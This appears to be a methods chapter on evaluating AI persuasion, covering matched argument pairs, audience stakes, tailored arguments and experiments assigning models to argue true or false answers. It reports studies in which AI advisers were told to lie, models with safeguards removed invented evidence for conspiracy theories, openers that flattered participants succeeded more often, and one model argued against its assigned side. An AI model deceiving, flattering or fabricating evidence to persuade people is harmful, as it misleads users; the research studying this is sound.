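Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's evidence for the congestion charge contributes to its persuasion effect. She could write the following pair:

- Good evidence: "After another city began charging cars, its buses became a quarter faster. In the same year, the city repainted two hundred bus stops."
- Poor evidence: "After another city began charging cars, its buses became a quarter faster. In the same year, the city bought two hundred faster buses."

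The promised benefit, the figures and the number of words are the same, but only the new buses could explain the improvement without the charge. (The good version is still only one city, so it is better evidence, not proof.)

The version without the sentence about new buses has a harmless sentence in the same position, which keeps the two versions the same length. Adding a sentence to only one version, much as the oral exam text did with its sentence about tutorials, would make that version longer, and a longer message might seem better informed or be more tedious to read. Sorm avoided strengthening an argument with supporting evidence because that would also have added length. The evaluator should also ask some readers how easy each version is to follow, since equal length doesn't guarantee equal fluency.

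Test claims should be ones that the audience doesn't already strongly accept or reject. People who reject a claim may reject any argument for it, however good, and people who accept it can't be persuaded much further. Sorm asked 40 people to rate 70 claims before adding any arguments, and used only claims with an average between 3 and 5 on a 7-point scale. An average near 4 can also come from a divided audience, so the evaluator should check the spread of ratings too.

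**It helps to use several topics and several kinds of flaw.** If the bus example is the only pair, a null result might mean that people don't respond to evidence, or just that they don't think about where buses come from. With ten topics, one participant could read arguments with good evidence on five and poor evidence on the other five, while another participant gets the reverse. Everyone then contributes to both conditions, and nobody sees two versions of the same argument. However, a long series of good and bad arguments may teach people to look for flaws, so it's worth checking whether argument quality affects them more towards the end.

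Judges who don't know which version is meant to be better should check the strength of the arguments. Ordinary readers' ratings can't replace the judges' ratings, because readers may rate two versions as equally strong even though the evidence differs. Such ratings show the evaluator that readers missed the difference. Throwing out every pair whose flaw readers missed would make people look good at judging evidence in the pairs that remain.

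Readers should judge valence, because the audience's opinion is what matters here. The bus pair could fail this check. Someone who likes the idea of new buses may find the poor version more attractive, which would hide some of the effect of its weaker evidence. The evaluator should ask people outside the main experiment how much they want the benefit, so that the question doesn't affect anyone's answers about the charge.

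A valence check needs enough raters to show that the versions are close, which a non-significant difference alone doesn't show. Suppose 100 readers of each version rate the benefit from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.6 and 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference is 0.1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so one version could still be half a point more attractive. With 400 readers of each, the interval would shrink to about −0.1 to 0.3. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

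The test should include a group that reads no argument. Sorm's main experiment had no such group, so it can't show whether her weak arguments were less persuasive than her strong ones or backfired. The evaluator should also ask everyone how likely the charge is to make buses faster and whether they support it. If better evidence changes the first answer but not the second, people understood the evidence but don't care enough about faster buses to change their minds about the charge.

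## Giving the same argument to audiences with different stakes

Researchers can use a matched pair of texts to test whether better evidence persuades one audience more. The complementary design gives the same text to different audiences. If residents who want the congestion charge and residents who dread it read the same text, the evidence, length and style are identical for both groups, so any difference in their reactions must come from differences between the readers.

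In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) showed 840 UK adults the same arguments about immigration. People favourable towards immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, while people opposed to immigrants rated the anti-immigrant arguments as stronger.

### Reading the interaction

The design needs arguments on both sides. Suppose supporters and opponents of the charge each rate one argument for it and one against it, from 0 to 100:

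| | Argument for the charge | Argument against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70 | 50 |
| Opponents | 45 | 65 |

An experimenter who used only the argument for the charge would see a 25-point gap between supporters and opponents. Part of that gap arises because supporters give higher ratings on average, whichever side the argument takes, with a mean of 60 across the two arguments compared with the opponents' 55.

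The interaction between audience and argument direction removes this difference. Supporters rate the argument for the charge 20 points above the one against it, and opponents rate it 20 points below, so the interaction is 20 − (−20) = 40. If it were zero, both groups would prefer the same argument by the same amount, perhaps because it was better.

The 40-point figure is easy to misread because each group favours its own side by only 20 points. If good evidence raised ratings by 10 points, the fair comparison would be with the 20, not the 40.

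To measure the effect of evidence in the same experiment, the researcher needs good and bad arguments on each side. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities*, a preprint, reports three preregistered studies with 3,000 participants in which the researchers varied which side of the climate change debate an argument supported and, independently, whether it was logical. They concluded that in neutral contexts people's prior beliefs dominated their judgements, and that party and logic had smaller effects.

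### What an odds ratio of 16 means

In the first study, about 1,200 people each judged the strength of roughly 22 arguments from a set of 46. In the regression tables, the odds ratio is 1.49 for logical quality and 16.1 for the interaction between prior belief and argument direction.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people call 45% of illogical arguments strong and 55% of logical ones, the odds ratio is about 1.49. If those figures were 20% and 80%, the odds ratio would be 16.

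Odds ratios multiply, so we should compare their logarithms. The logarithms of 16.1 and 1.49 are 2.78 and 0.40, which makes the effect of taking sides about seven times that of logic, not eleven times, as dividing the odds ratios would suggest. Even the figure of seven depends on the units of measurement.

Each argument was either logical or illogical, so the odds ratio of 1.49 for logic covers the whole difference. Prior belief is a scale, and its odds ratio of 16.1 is for one unit, but the tables don't state what a unit is. If one unit is the distance from undecided to firm believer, a firm believer's odds of calling an argument strong are about 16 times higher when it supports her side. If one unit is the whole distance from firm sceptic to firm believer, she is half a unit from the middle and her odds are only about 4 times higher (√16.1). With a unit a tenth of the size, the same answers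 would have produced an odds ratio of 1.32 for prior belief, which is smaller than the one for logic.

The 1.49 also applies only to someone at the zero point of the belief and party scales, because the model lets the effect of logic vary with both. And the results differ between models and between sets of arguments. The fuller model in this table lets the effects of logic and direction vary from person to person, and the effects of belief and party vary from argument to argument:

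| | Logical quality | Prior belief × direction |
|---|---|---|
| 46 arguments, simpler model | 1.49 | 16.1 |
| 46 arguments, fuller model | 1.57 | 9.95 |
| 42 other arguments, simpler model | 2.45 | 4.40 |
| 42 other arguments, fuller model | 2.61 | 5.49 |

For the set of 46, belief mattered more than logic however the unit is read. For the set of 42, which mattered more depends on that reading. If one unit is the whole distance from sceptic to believer, a firm believer's preference for her own side is √4.40, or 2.1, which is less than the 2.45 for logic. The preprint's conclusion is therefore better supported for some arguments than for others.

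In the tables, logical quality made more difference to arguments on the reader's own side in the set of 46, and there was no clear difference between the two sides in the set of 42. If people look for flaws mainly in arguments they dislike, logical quality should make more difference to those arguments.

In the second study, people relied less on their prior beliefs when the researchers placed arguments in hostile partisan contexts, because they judged arguments on their own side more harshly. In the fuller model, the interaction fell from 12.7 to 4.9, while the effect of logic hardly changed. In the third study, brief warnings about possible fallacies raised the odds ratio for logic from 2.5 to 3.4, mainly because people thought less of the weak arguments. An evaluator who tells participants to watch for bad reasoning will therefore probably make them look like better judges than users of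 an ordinary chatbot.

Researchers often use party as a stand-in for belief, but *Reasoning about climate change* shows that it is a rough one. The correlation between party and prior belief was 0.34 in one study and 0.44 in another, so party accounted for only 12% and 19% of the variation in belief. Most Republicans in these studies accepted that humans cause climate change. It is safer to ask each person about each claim, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did for eight claims in work described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. They too found that prior beliefs affected ratings more than argument quality did.

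### What people want and what they expect

People's prior beliefs usually match their desires. Someone who hates a congestion charge probably also expects it to fail, so if she dismisses evidence that it works, we can't tell whether she did so because the evidence was unwelcome or because it surprised her.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two using the 2016 US presidential election. Many people wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. For them, a poll favouring Trump was welcome but surprising, and a poll favouring Clinton was unwelcome but expected. The researchers recruited 900 people, aiming for equal numbers whose hopes and expectations matched and didn't match, and analysed the answers of 811:

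| | Expected Clinton to win | Expected Trump to win |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted Clinton to win | 279 | 91 |
| Wanted Trump to win | 314 | 127 |

Each person read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart, suggesting that either Clinton or Trump was likely to win. The researchers chose which candidate at random. People rated who they thought would win before and after reading the passage, on a scale from certainty about Clinton to certainty about Trump.

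Participants shifted their beliefs further towards the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted to win. They also shifted further when it contradicted their expectation, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. But the limits of the scale probably explain much of the second result. Someone already certain that Clinton will win can't become more certain after a poll that favours her, but can become much less certain after one that favours Trump.

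Tappin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 370 people who had started out less confident. The typical (median) movement towards the evidence, on a scale where full confidence is 50, was:

| The evidence was | Median movement |
|---|---|
| Welcome | 3.08 |
| Unwelcome | 0.71 |
| Expected | 1.78 |
| Surprising | 2.01 |

The difference between expected and surprising evidence had almost gone, but the one between welcome and unwelcome evidence remained. (The researchers also simulated 2,000 scores from the 189 least confident people and found the same pattern. That adds little, because a simulation contains no more information about people than the 189 real answers it is based on.)

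This is good evidence that desire affects factual beliefs, because the question was who *would* win, and wanting Trump to win was no reason to give a higher answer. The result also means that controlling for people's prior beliefs doesn't remove the effect of their desires on a persuasion score.

Distrust of pollsters might explain this result without wishful thinking. A Trump supporter who thinks pollsters favour Clinton should take a poll showing Trump ahead more seriously, because biased pollsters would rarely publish one. But once the researchers excluded people who had been almost certain from the start, supporters of both candidates showed a similar bias. For distrust to explain that, Clinton supporters would have to suspect the pollsters of favouring Trump. Some may well do so, but a common tendency to believe good news is a more natural explanation than two opposite suspicions.

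### Do unequal ratings show bias?

Most experiments don't separate desire from belief this carefully. Unequal ratings in those experiments are much weaker evidence of wishful thinking, because a person with different background beliefs may reasonably find a premise less plausible.

Suppose a consultancy reports that another city's buses became a quarter faster after it began charging cars. Before reading this, a supporter of the charge thinks there is a 0.7 chance that such an improvement happened, and an opponent thinks there is a 0.2 chance. They agree about the consultancy, which is a bit careless. It would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for both of them. Bayes' rule then gives:

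| | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.70 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| Opponent | 0.20 | 0.43 | +0.23 |

If the researcher asks how plausible the argument's premise is, the supporter will rate it about twice as high as the opponent. Neither has misused the evidence, and the calculation doesn't include either person's preferences.

The opponent's 0.2 may itself come from years of wishful thinking, or equally from living in a city where a similar scheme failed. Her rating of one argument isn't enough to tell which.

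Researchers can give people different stakes in the same argument by randomly assigning them to sides. In a Dutch experiment, researchers told 40 people they would debate whether ethnically mixed schools are desirable, and assigned each person to defend or attack the claim. Everyone received the same 16 arguments, some strong and some weak, and thought aloud while preparing. They used their criteria for good arguments to praise those that supported their assigned position and to criticize those that didn't.

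People who can recognize a flaw may therefore mention it only when it suits them. Different background beliefs are a less convincing explanation than usual, because the researchers assigned each person a claim to defend. However, debaters are supposed to find fault with the other side's arguments, so the participants may have kept a fairer assessment to themselves. This makes the experiment better evidence of how people use quality criteria than of what they end up believing.

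An evaluator could assign stakes without asking anyone to argue. She could promise half her participants £5 if buses in a particular city became faster after it introduced a charge, and the other half £5 if they didn't. Everyone would then read the same argument and estimate the chance that the buses became faster. If the first half gave higher estimates, the likely reason would be that they wanted that result, since random assignment makes the two halves' background beliefs similar on average. A null result would be weaker evidence, because £5 may matter little to people compared with how strongly some residents feel about traffic noise.

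Another approach is to attribute the same reason to different people. *The partisan penalty* tests whether people judge a reason as weaker when it comes from a supporter of the other party. This keeps the text and the audience's beliefs about the subject the same. But people can reasonably give more weight to a reliable source, so the cleanest version would use reasons that readers can check for themselves.

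### Moving in the same direction

If people accept welcome arguments and reject unwelcome ones, the same evidence should drive opposed groups further apart. In a classic 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, described in Guess and Coppock (2020), students who supported or opposed the death penalty read mixed scientific evidence about whether it deters crime. Afterwards, supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty and opponents less favourable.

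Later experiments have mostly failed to find this. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock found that people moved towards the information they received, even when it contradicted their views. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 survey experiments and found no subgroup that moved away from the information. The changes were small but in most cases lasted at least ten days. In his book manuscript *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock goes further, claiming that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount.

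*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports a test of 11 climate messages and exercises on 51,224 people in 60 countries. Their effects on belief in climate change showed no statistically significant difference between liberals and conservatives. Each condition included around 2,100 people from each side, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in the effect of any one message or exercise. For comparison, the existing gap in belief between liberals and conservatives was 0.29, and it would stay the same if both groups moved equally.

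An argument's rating partly reflects the reader's starting view, while belief change subtracts it, so the two can give different results. In the consultancy example, the opponent found the premise half as plausible as the supporter did, but the opponent's belief moved slightly further. In one experiment with real people on social and political topics, participants gave higher ratings to arguments that fitted their existing views, yet reading the arguments didn't polarise them. How far their beliefs moved depended on both the quality and the direction of the evidence.

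If opponents of the charge rate a model's argument poorly, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that it failed to persuade them. Asking about their belief before and after the argument would detect persuasion that perceived argument strength scales would miss.

Coppock's finding is partly compatible with Tappin's. In Tappin's less confident group, the typical person also moved towards unwelcome evidence, but not as far as towards welcome evidence. The findings differ mainly on whether people move "about the same amount" in both cases, and most experiments are too small to settle that. Suppose the congestion-charge test has 1,000 participants, half of them supporters, and scores with a standard deviation of 25. If the model moves supporters by 9 points and opponents by 5, the difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether both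 groups moved equally or supporters moved nearly twice as far.

The speaker can matter more than the information. Baxter-King et al. (2025) tested public health messages, including some on booster shots. When information worked, it moved members of both parties by similar amounts. Endorsements sometimes polarised people, depending on how they felt about the endorser. A test that mixes evidence with endorsements could therefore show polarisation that the evidence didn't cause.

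If an argument shifts both groups' opinions by the same amount, that is some evidence that people aren't simply accepting what they want to hear. It doesn't show that the argument was good, because a confident tone or a long list of irrelevant facts could impress both groups equally.

### When the model knows its audience

The fixed-text design requires every audience to receive the same argument, but an AI model can adapt its argument to the person it is talking to. Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponent in a debate. Comparing debates with and without such information can show how much it adds to a persuasion score, but not whether the model found better reasons or reasons that appealed more to its opponent.

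Tailoring an argument can give someone a better reason to accept its conclusion, but it can also encourage wishful thinking. Suppose the model learns that a resident's son has asthma and talks about cleaner air instead of faster buses. If its evidence that the charge will clean the air is no better than its evidence that the charge will speed up buses, the argument is no stronger. It may still give her a better reason to support the charge, because her son's health is a legitimate consideration in deciding what the city should do. But if she also becomes more confident that the charge will clean the air, without any extra evidence, the tailoring has encouraged wishful thinking.

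If the model instead learns that she is a statistician who distrusts comparisons with a single city, and gives her figures from twenty cities, its reasons are better for her and would be better for everyone else too.

Personalisation added little in the larger experiments described earlier, so how well an argument fits the individual is unlikely to explain most of the persuasion effect in those tests. Personalisation based on richer information, such as months of someone's conversations with a chatbot, could still have a larger effect.

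Tailoring also gives a model more opportunity to offend. *Confronting Core Issues* asked people which political issues they cared about most, then used an older model, GPT-3, to write personalised arguments against their positions. Attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. This limits the finding that opposed groups move together, and suggests that tone can reverse an argument's effect when the reader cares enough about the subject.

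To find out what tailoring changes, an evaluator can swap the texts. She has the model write one argument for drivers, one for bus passengers and one for residents in general, then gives all three to both audiences. The persuasion effects might be:

| | Read by drivers | Read by passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for drivers | 8 | 5 |
| Written for passengers | 4 | 9 |
| Written for residents in general | 5 | 6 |

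The tailored texts average 8.5 points with their intended readers and 4.5 with others, while the general text averages 5.5. Tailoring therefore gains 3 points over the general text, but only with the intended readers. If the tailored texts had scored 8.5 with everyone, the model would probably have written better or longer arguments when it had a particular reader in mind, and matching the arguments to that reader would have contributed little to the gain.

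The swap shows that the gain comes from matching the text to its audience, but such matching can be legitimate. For example, a driver may need an answer about parking that a passenger doesn't. The evaluator should also have judges rate how well each text's evidence supports its claims, without knowing whom it was written for. Readers should be asked how likely they think the promised consequences are. If the judges rate the tailored text's evidence no higher but its intended readers think the consequences are more likely, the tailoring has probably made the claims more believable without making them better supported.

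Evaluators can't swap texts in a live conversation, because the model's later replies depend on what the person says, but they can give the model a different participant's profile. If the model persuades people just as well with the wrong profile, the personal information isn't making it more persuasive. The false details shouldn't be ones the model is likely to mention, since a participant who drives to work will notice the mistake if the model refers to her bus commute.

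## Assigning models to argue for true and false answers

An evaluator can measure a model's truth advantage by taking questions with known answers, randomly assigning the model to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, and comparing how often it succeeds in each case. Unlike a text swap, this test works in live conversations, and nobody has to judge the quality of what the model wrote.

The test relies on true claims usually having better evidence. If people respond to evidence, the model should persuade them more often when it argues for the true answer. If they respond only to confidence and length, it should be equally persuasive with either answer, provided it writes as much and as confidently for both.

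Evaluators can remove most conclusion desirability by choosing questions whose answers few people care about, such as which way a helium balloon moves when a car accelerates. People may still want their first answer to have been right, so an evaluator can have the model always argue against that answer. That desire then works against the model whether it is arguing for a true answer or a false one.

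Someone judging a conspiracy theory may distrust the government, enjoy being in on a secret, or find the idea horrifying. Randomly assigning which side a model argues doesn't remove these feelings. If people want the theory to be true, a model arguing for it has an advantage over one arguing against it.

### Thirty puzzles

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was about the balloon, which moves forwards because the heavier air in the car shifts towards the back. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a pilot got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

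Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the AI advisers which answer to argue for and allowed them to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. It was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed, so it argued for the truth only if the participant had been wrong. The four experiments differed as follows:

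| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5 or a bare hint | Some were, at random | The one they were most confidently right about |
| 4 | 386 adults recruited online | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One they were confident about |

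An adviser succeeded if the participant chose its answer afterwards. Some people would have switched anyway, so the researchers estimated the chance of a spontaneous switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence. Someone with no confidence would switch 50% of the time, and someone 20% confident would switch 40% of the time. The advisers in the first experiment succeeded in 79% of the fifth conversations, about twice that rate.

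An adviser's record made a large difference to how often the adviser succeeded when participants learned the right answers. In the first experiment, which gave this feedback, advisers succeeded 95% of the time after four correct answers and 61% after four wrong ones. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. The figures were 67% and 21% with feedback, and 38% and 48% without it. The difference without feedback could easily be due to chance.

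This complicates the measurement of the truth advantage. An adviser who always tells the truth gets the benefit of both today's true answer and yesterday's. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled only the conversations in which the truth of the answer didn't depend on the adviser's record. These were everyone's first conversation, and the fifth conversation in all the experiments except the third. They also left out conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start:

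| Adviser and conversation | Conversations | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first | 290 | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| AI, fifth | 387 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Human, first | 56 | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| Human, fifth | 122 | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

The human advisers had 56 first conversations, too few to show whether their truth advantage really grew. Chance could also explain the 3-point difference for AI advisers in the fifth conversation, but it is unlikely to explain the 22-point difference in the first.

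### Why confidence matters

The AI's truth advantage probably shrank because the researchers chose different questions for the fifth conversation. Participants' initial confidence averaged 90% for the questions in their first conversation and 47% for those in their fifth, because the first two experiments deliberately used questions that participants were unsure about.

Jones and colleagues estimated how the AI advisers' success would vary with confidence:

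| Initial confidence | True answer, to someone who was wrong | False answer, to someone who was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The truth advantage is about 1 point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. Almost all of the difference comes from people who were confident and right, who were much harder to talk out of their answers than people who were unsure. People who were confident and wrong gave up their answers nearly as easily as unsure people did.

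So a truth advantage depends on what the audience already knows, and can rise even if the arguments don't improve. A physics teacher who hears a bad explanation of the balloon may remember a fact that contradicts it, while someone who guessed has nothing to compare it with. The same arguments could therefore give a model a large truth advantage among teachers and none among their pupils.

Confidence is only a rough sign of knowledge. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate, but no harder to persuade.

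### A hint with no reasons

The third experiment tested whether people who know the answer would reject a wrong one however it was presented. Some participants received a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message that stated which answer was correct and gave no reasons.

In the last round, the adviser always argued for a false answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. Conversations succeeded 42% of the time and hints 17%, so conversation added 25 points to the success rate of false claims.

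Hints also make it possible to check whether some of the answers were easier to believe on their own. Among participants who got no feedback, the earlier rounds went like this:

| | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

True answers had no advantage over false ones when given as hints, so they weren't more believable in themselves. The 33-point truth advantage appeared only when people could discuss the answer. For example, a participant who is told that the balloon moves backwards may not object until the adviser tries to explain why.

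However, the table doesn't separate the effect of truth from that of the adviser's record, because each participant in this experiment had an adviser who was either right in all four early rounds or wrong in all four. In the very first conversations without feedback, the success rates were 65% for true answers and 59% for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It isn't clear why the gap then grew, since participants never learned which answers were right.

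A bare hint controls for the plausibility of an answer, but not for style. The conversations also had more rapport, fluency and words than the hint. To measure how much the reasons contributed, the experiment would have needed an adviser who chatted for as long without giving reasons.

Participants have little reason to want a particular answer to a neutral puzzle, but a friendly style may still sway them. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

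### Persuaders who give up or can't lie well

A persuader who argues half-heartedly for false answers will also show a truth advantage. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers abandoned their position in 8.0% of the conversations where it was false, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where it was true.

Many of these concessions came from one puzzle. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so on which day is the jar half full? The answer is day 9. AI advisers assigned to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

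Advisers conceded in only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations used to measure the truth advantage. Removing those conversations reduced the overall advantage from 10 points to 8, just short of statistical significance. But removing them may also bias the result, because an adviser is most likely to concede to someone who understands the question well, so the evaluator would exclude some of the people who had caught the model lying.

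In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. It was more persuasive than the human advisers, succeeding in 83% of all conversations compared with their 65%. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 succeeded with 78% of true answers and 63% of false ones, a truth advantage of 15 percentage points. The human advisers' truth advantage was 32 points, but the difference between the two advantages could be due to chance.

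Human advisers may have done worse with false answers because they found it hard to lie. They had answered all the questions before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued for the answer they had given, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. When they argued for a different answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was true and 26% if it was false.

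Someone who struggles to defend a claim they don't believe will have a larger truth advantage, even if the audience can't tell good reasons from bad ones. So if a model has a smaller truth advantage than a person, an evaluator can't assume that the model's audience was less discerning, because the model may just be better at arguing for false answers.

### Conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true position.

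The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's side. The truth advantage is the effect of arguing against the theory minus the effect of arguing for it:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
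| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

The AIs had permission to invent evidence in every row except the third. The truth advantage was close to zero for both versions of GPT-4o that had this permission, and the newer models showed no consistent advantage either way.

The study had no control group that discussed something else, since earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to show that people changed their beliefs, but riskier if the aim is to measure a truth advantage. Suppose something other than the arguments, such as an attraction to conspiracy theories, pushed everyone 2 points towards belief. The arguments themselves would then have had effects of 11.6 and 14.1 points in the first row, instead of 13.6 and 12.1, and the truth advantage would be 2.5 points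 instead of −1.5. The truth advantage shifts by twice the size of the push because the push increases one measured effect and reduces the other.

In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference the averages don't show. True arguments may be better at changing minds completely. But some of the difference could be because beliefs started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could move down 40 points but not up 40.

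People in that study also rated the pro-conspiracy AI's arguments as stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and found it more collaborative. They had chosen theories they thought might be true, so an AI that agreed with their suspicions may have been more pleasant to talk to. An evaluator who relied on perceived argument strength would have concluded that the conspiracies had the better case.

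### Telling the model to be accurate

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the pro-conspiracy effect from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against the theories hardly changed. One reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the pro-conspiracy conversations, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

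Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory, but their figures suggest that these conversations explain less than half of it. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or about 7.6 points. So roughly 4 of the 7 lost points came from weaker persuasion, and the other 3 from these refusals.

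This is some evidence that false claims helped the model persuade people of the conspiracies. However, the researchers also tried to compare similar cases by including only those in which the model would have been willing to argue for the theory. The truth advantage in those cases was 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1), so it may be very small. A model can also mislead with accurate facts. Even in the quarter of truth-constrained conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracies rose by about 5 points.

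GPT-5.2 is an extreme case of a model not following instructions. When the researchers asked it to argue for the conspiracy, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations and mostly argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Its score would therefore show a very large truth advantage, even if its users would have believed anything it said.

That score is useful for judging how dangerous the model is in practice, but not for judging whether people can resist bad arguments. Evaluators should report results for all conversations and, separately, for those in which the model tried to argue for its assigned side.

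### What people were willing to post

In the study of the newer models, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When an AI argued for the theory, no model raised the proportion willing to post in favour by more than 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

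Refusals exaggerate this difference too. The shift in posting was 28 times as large for arguments against the theories as for arguments supporting them when the researchers counted every conversation, but about three times as large when they counted only those in which the model complied.

Even a threefold difference isn't good evidence that people recognized the better argument, because the difference was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the AI's side. It is still striking, given that the models which complied changed beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing a false story can damage their reputation. For example, someone who half believes that the moon landing was faked may not want her colleagues to know.

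### Paid persuaders and paid quiz takers

People might be more careful about the truth if mistakes cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting them to choose an assigned answer. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz alone, with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and the researchers randomly chose whether the persuader would argue for the right or wrong answer to each one.

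Quiz takers chose the assigned answer this often:

| Persuader | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

These figures count everyone who ended up with the assigned answer, including those who would have chosen it anyway, so the gaps of 43 points for Claude and 50 for the humans do not measure the truth advantage alone. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. A persuader who said nothing would therefore have "succeeded" with about 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an apparent truth advantage of 40 points.

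A better measure is how much each persuader changed people's accuracy. Claude raised it by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when arguing for wrong ones. The human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. On this measure, neither Claude nor the humans were more persuasive when arguing for right answers.

But only about 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, so a truthful persuader had far fewer people to convince than a deceptive one. Dividing each change by the share of answers that could have changed gives a different result:

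| Persuader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 / 29.8 = 41% | 15.1 / 70.2 = 22% | 19 points |
| Paid humans | 7.8 / 29.8 = 26% | 7.8 / 70.2 = 11% | 15 points |

This is the closest match to the puzzle experiments, which measured the truth advantage among people who disagreed with the adviser. The calculation is rough because it assumes that nobody moved away from the persuader's answer. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the share of people who chose it was six or seven points higher than their reported accuracy. The higher figures would give a larger truth advantage. An evaluator can avoid these problems by recording each person's answer before the conversation starts.

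### Do the three studies agree?

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The conspiracy study excluded confident people and found no consistent truth advantage. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among people who were unsure of their answers but a substantial one among those who were confident. The paid quiz takers got 70% of the answers right on their own, so many of them knew something that could help them resist a false claim.

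This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their models, payments and questions. The best test would compare people who had learned the relevant physics with people who hadn't, using the same puzzles and the same model.

The studies' findings on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser are harder to reconcile. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became about 1.6 points less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers didn't change significantly. In the puzzle experiments, people who got no feedback trusted a consistently wrong adviser as much as a consistently right one.

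One possible explanation is that the quiz takers had more chances to notice when Claude argued for a wrong answer, because they saw ten questions instead of five and had some knowledge of their own. After remaining at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, quiz takers followed its advice less often, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. People who remain that confident may be harder to persuade in general, but there was no similar drop with human persuaders.

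### Right answers for the wrong reasons

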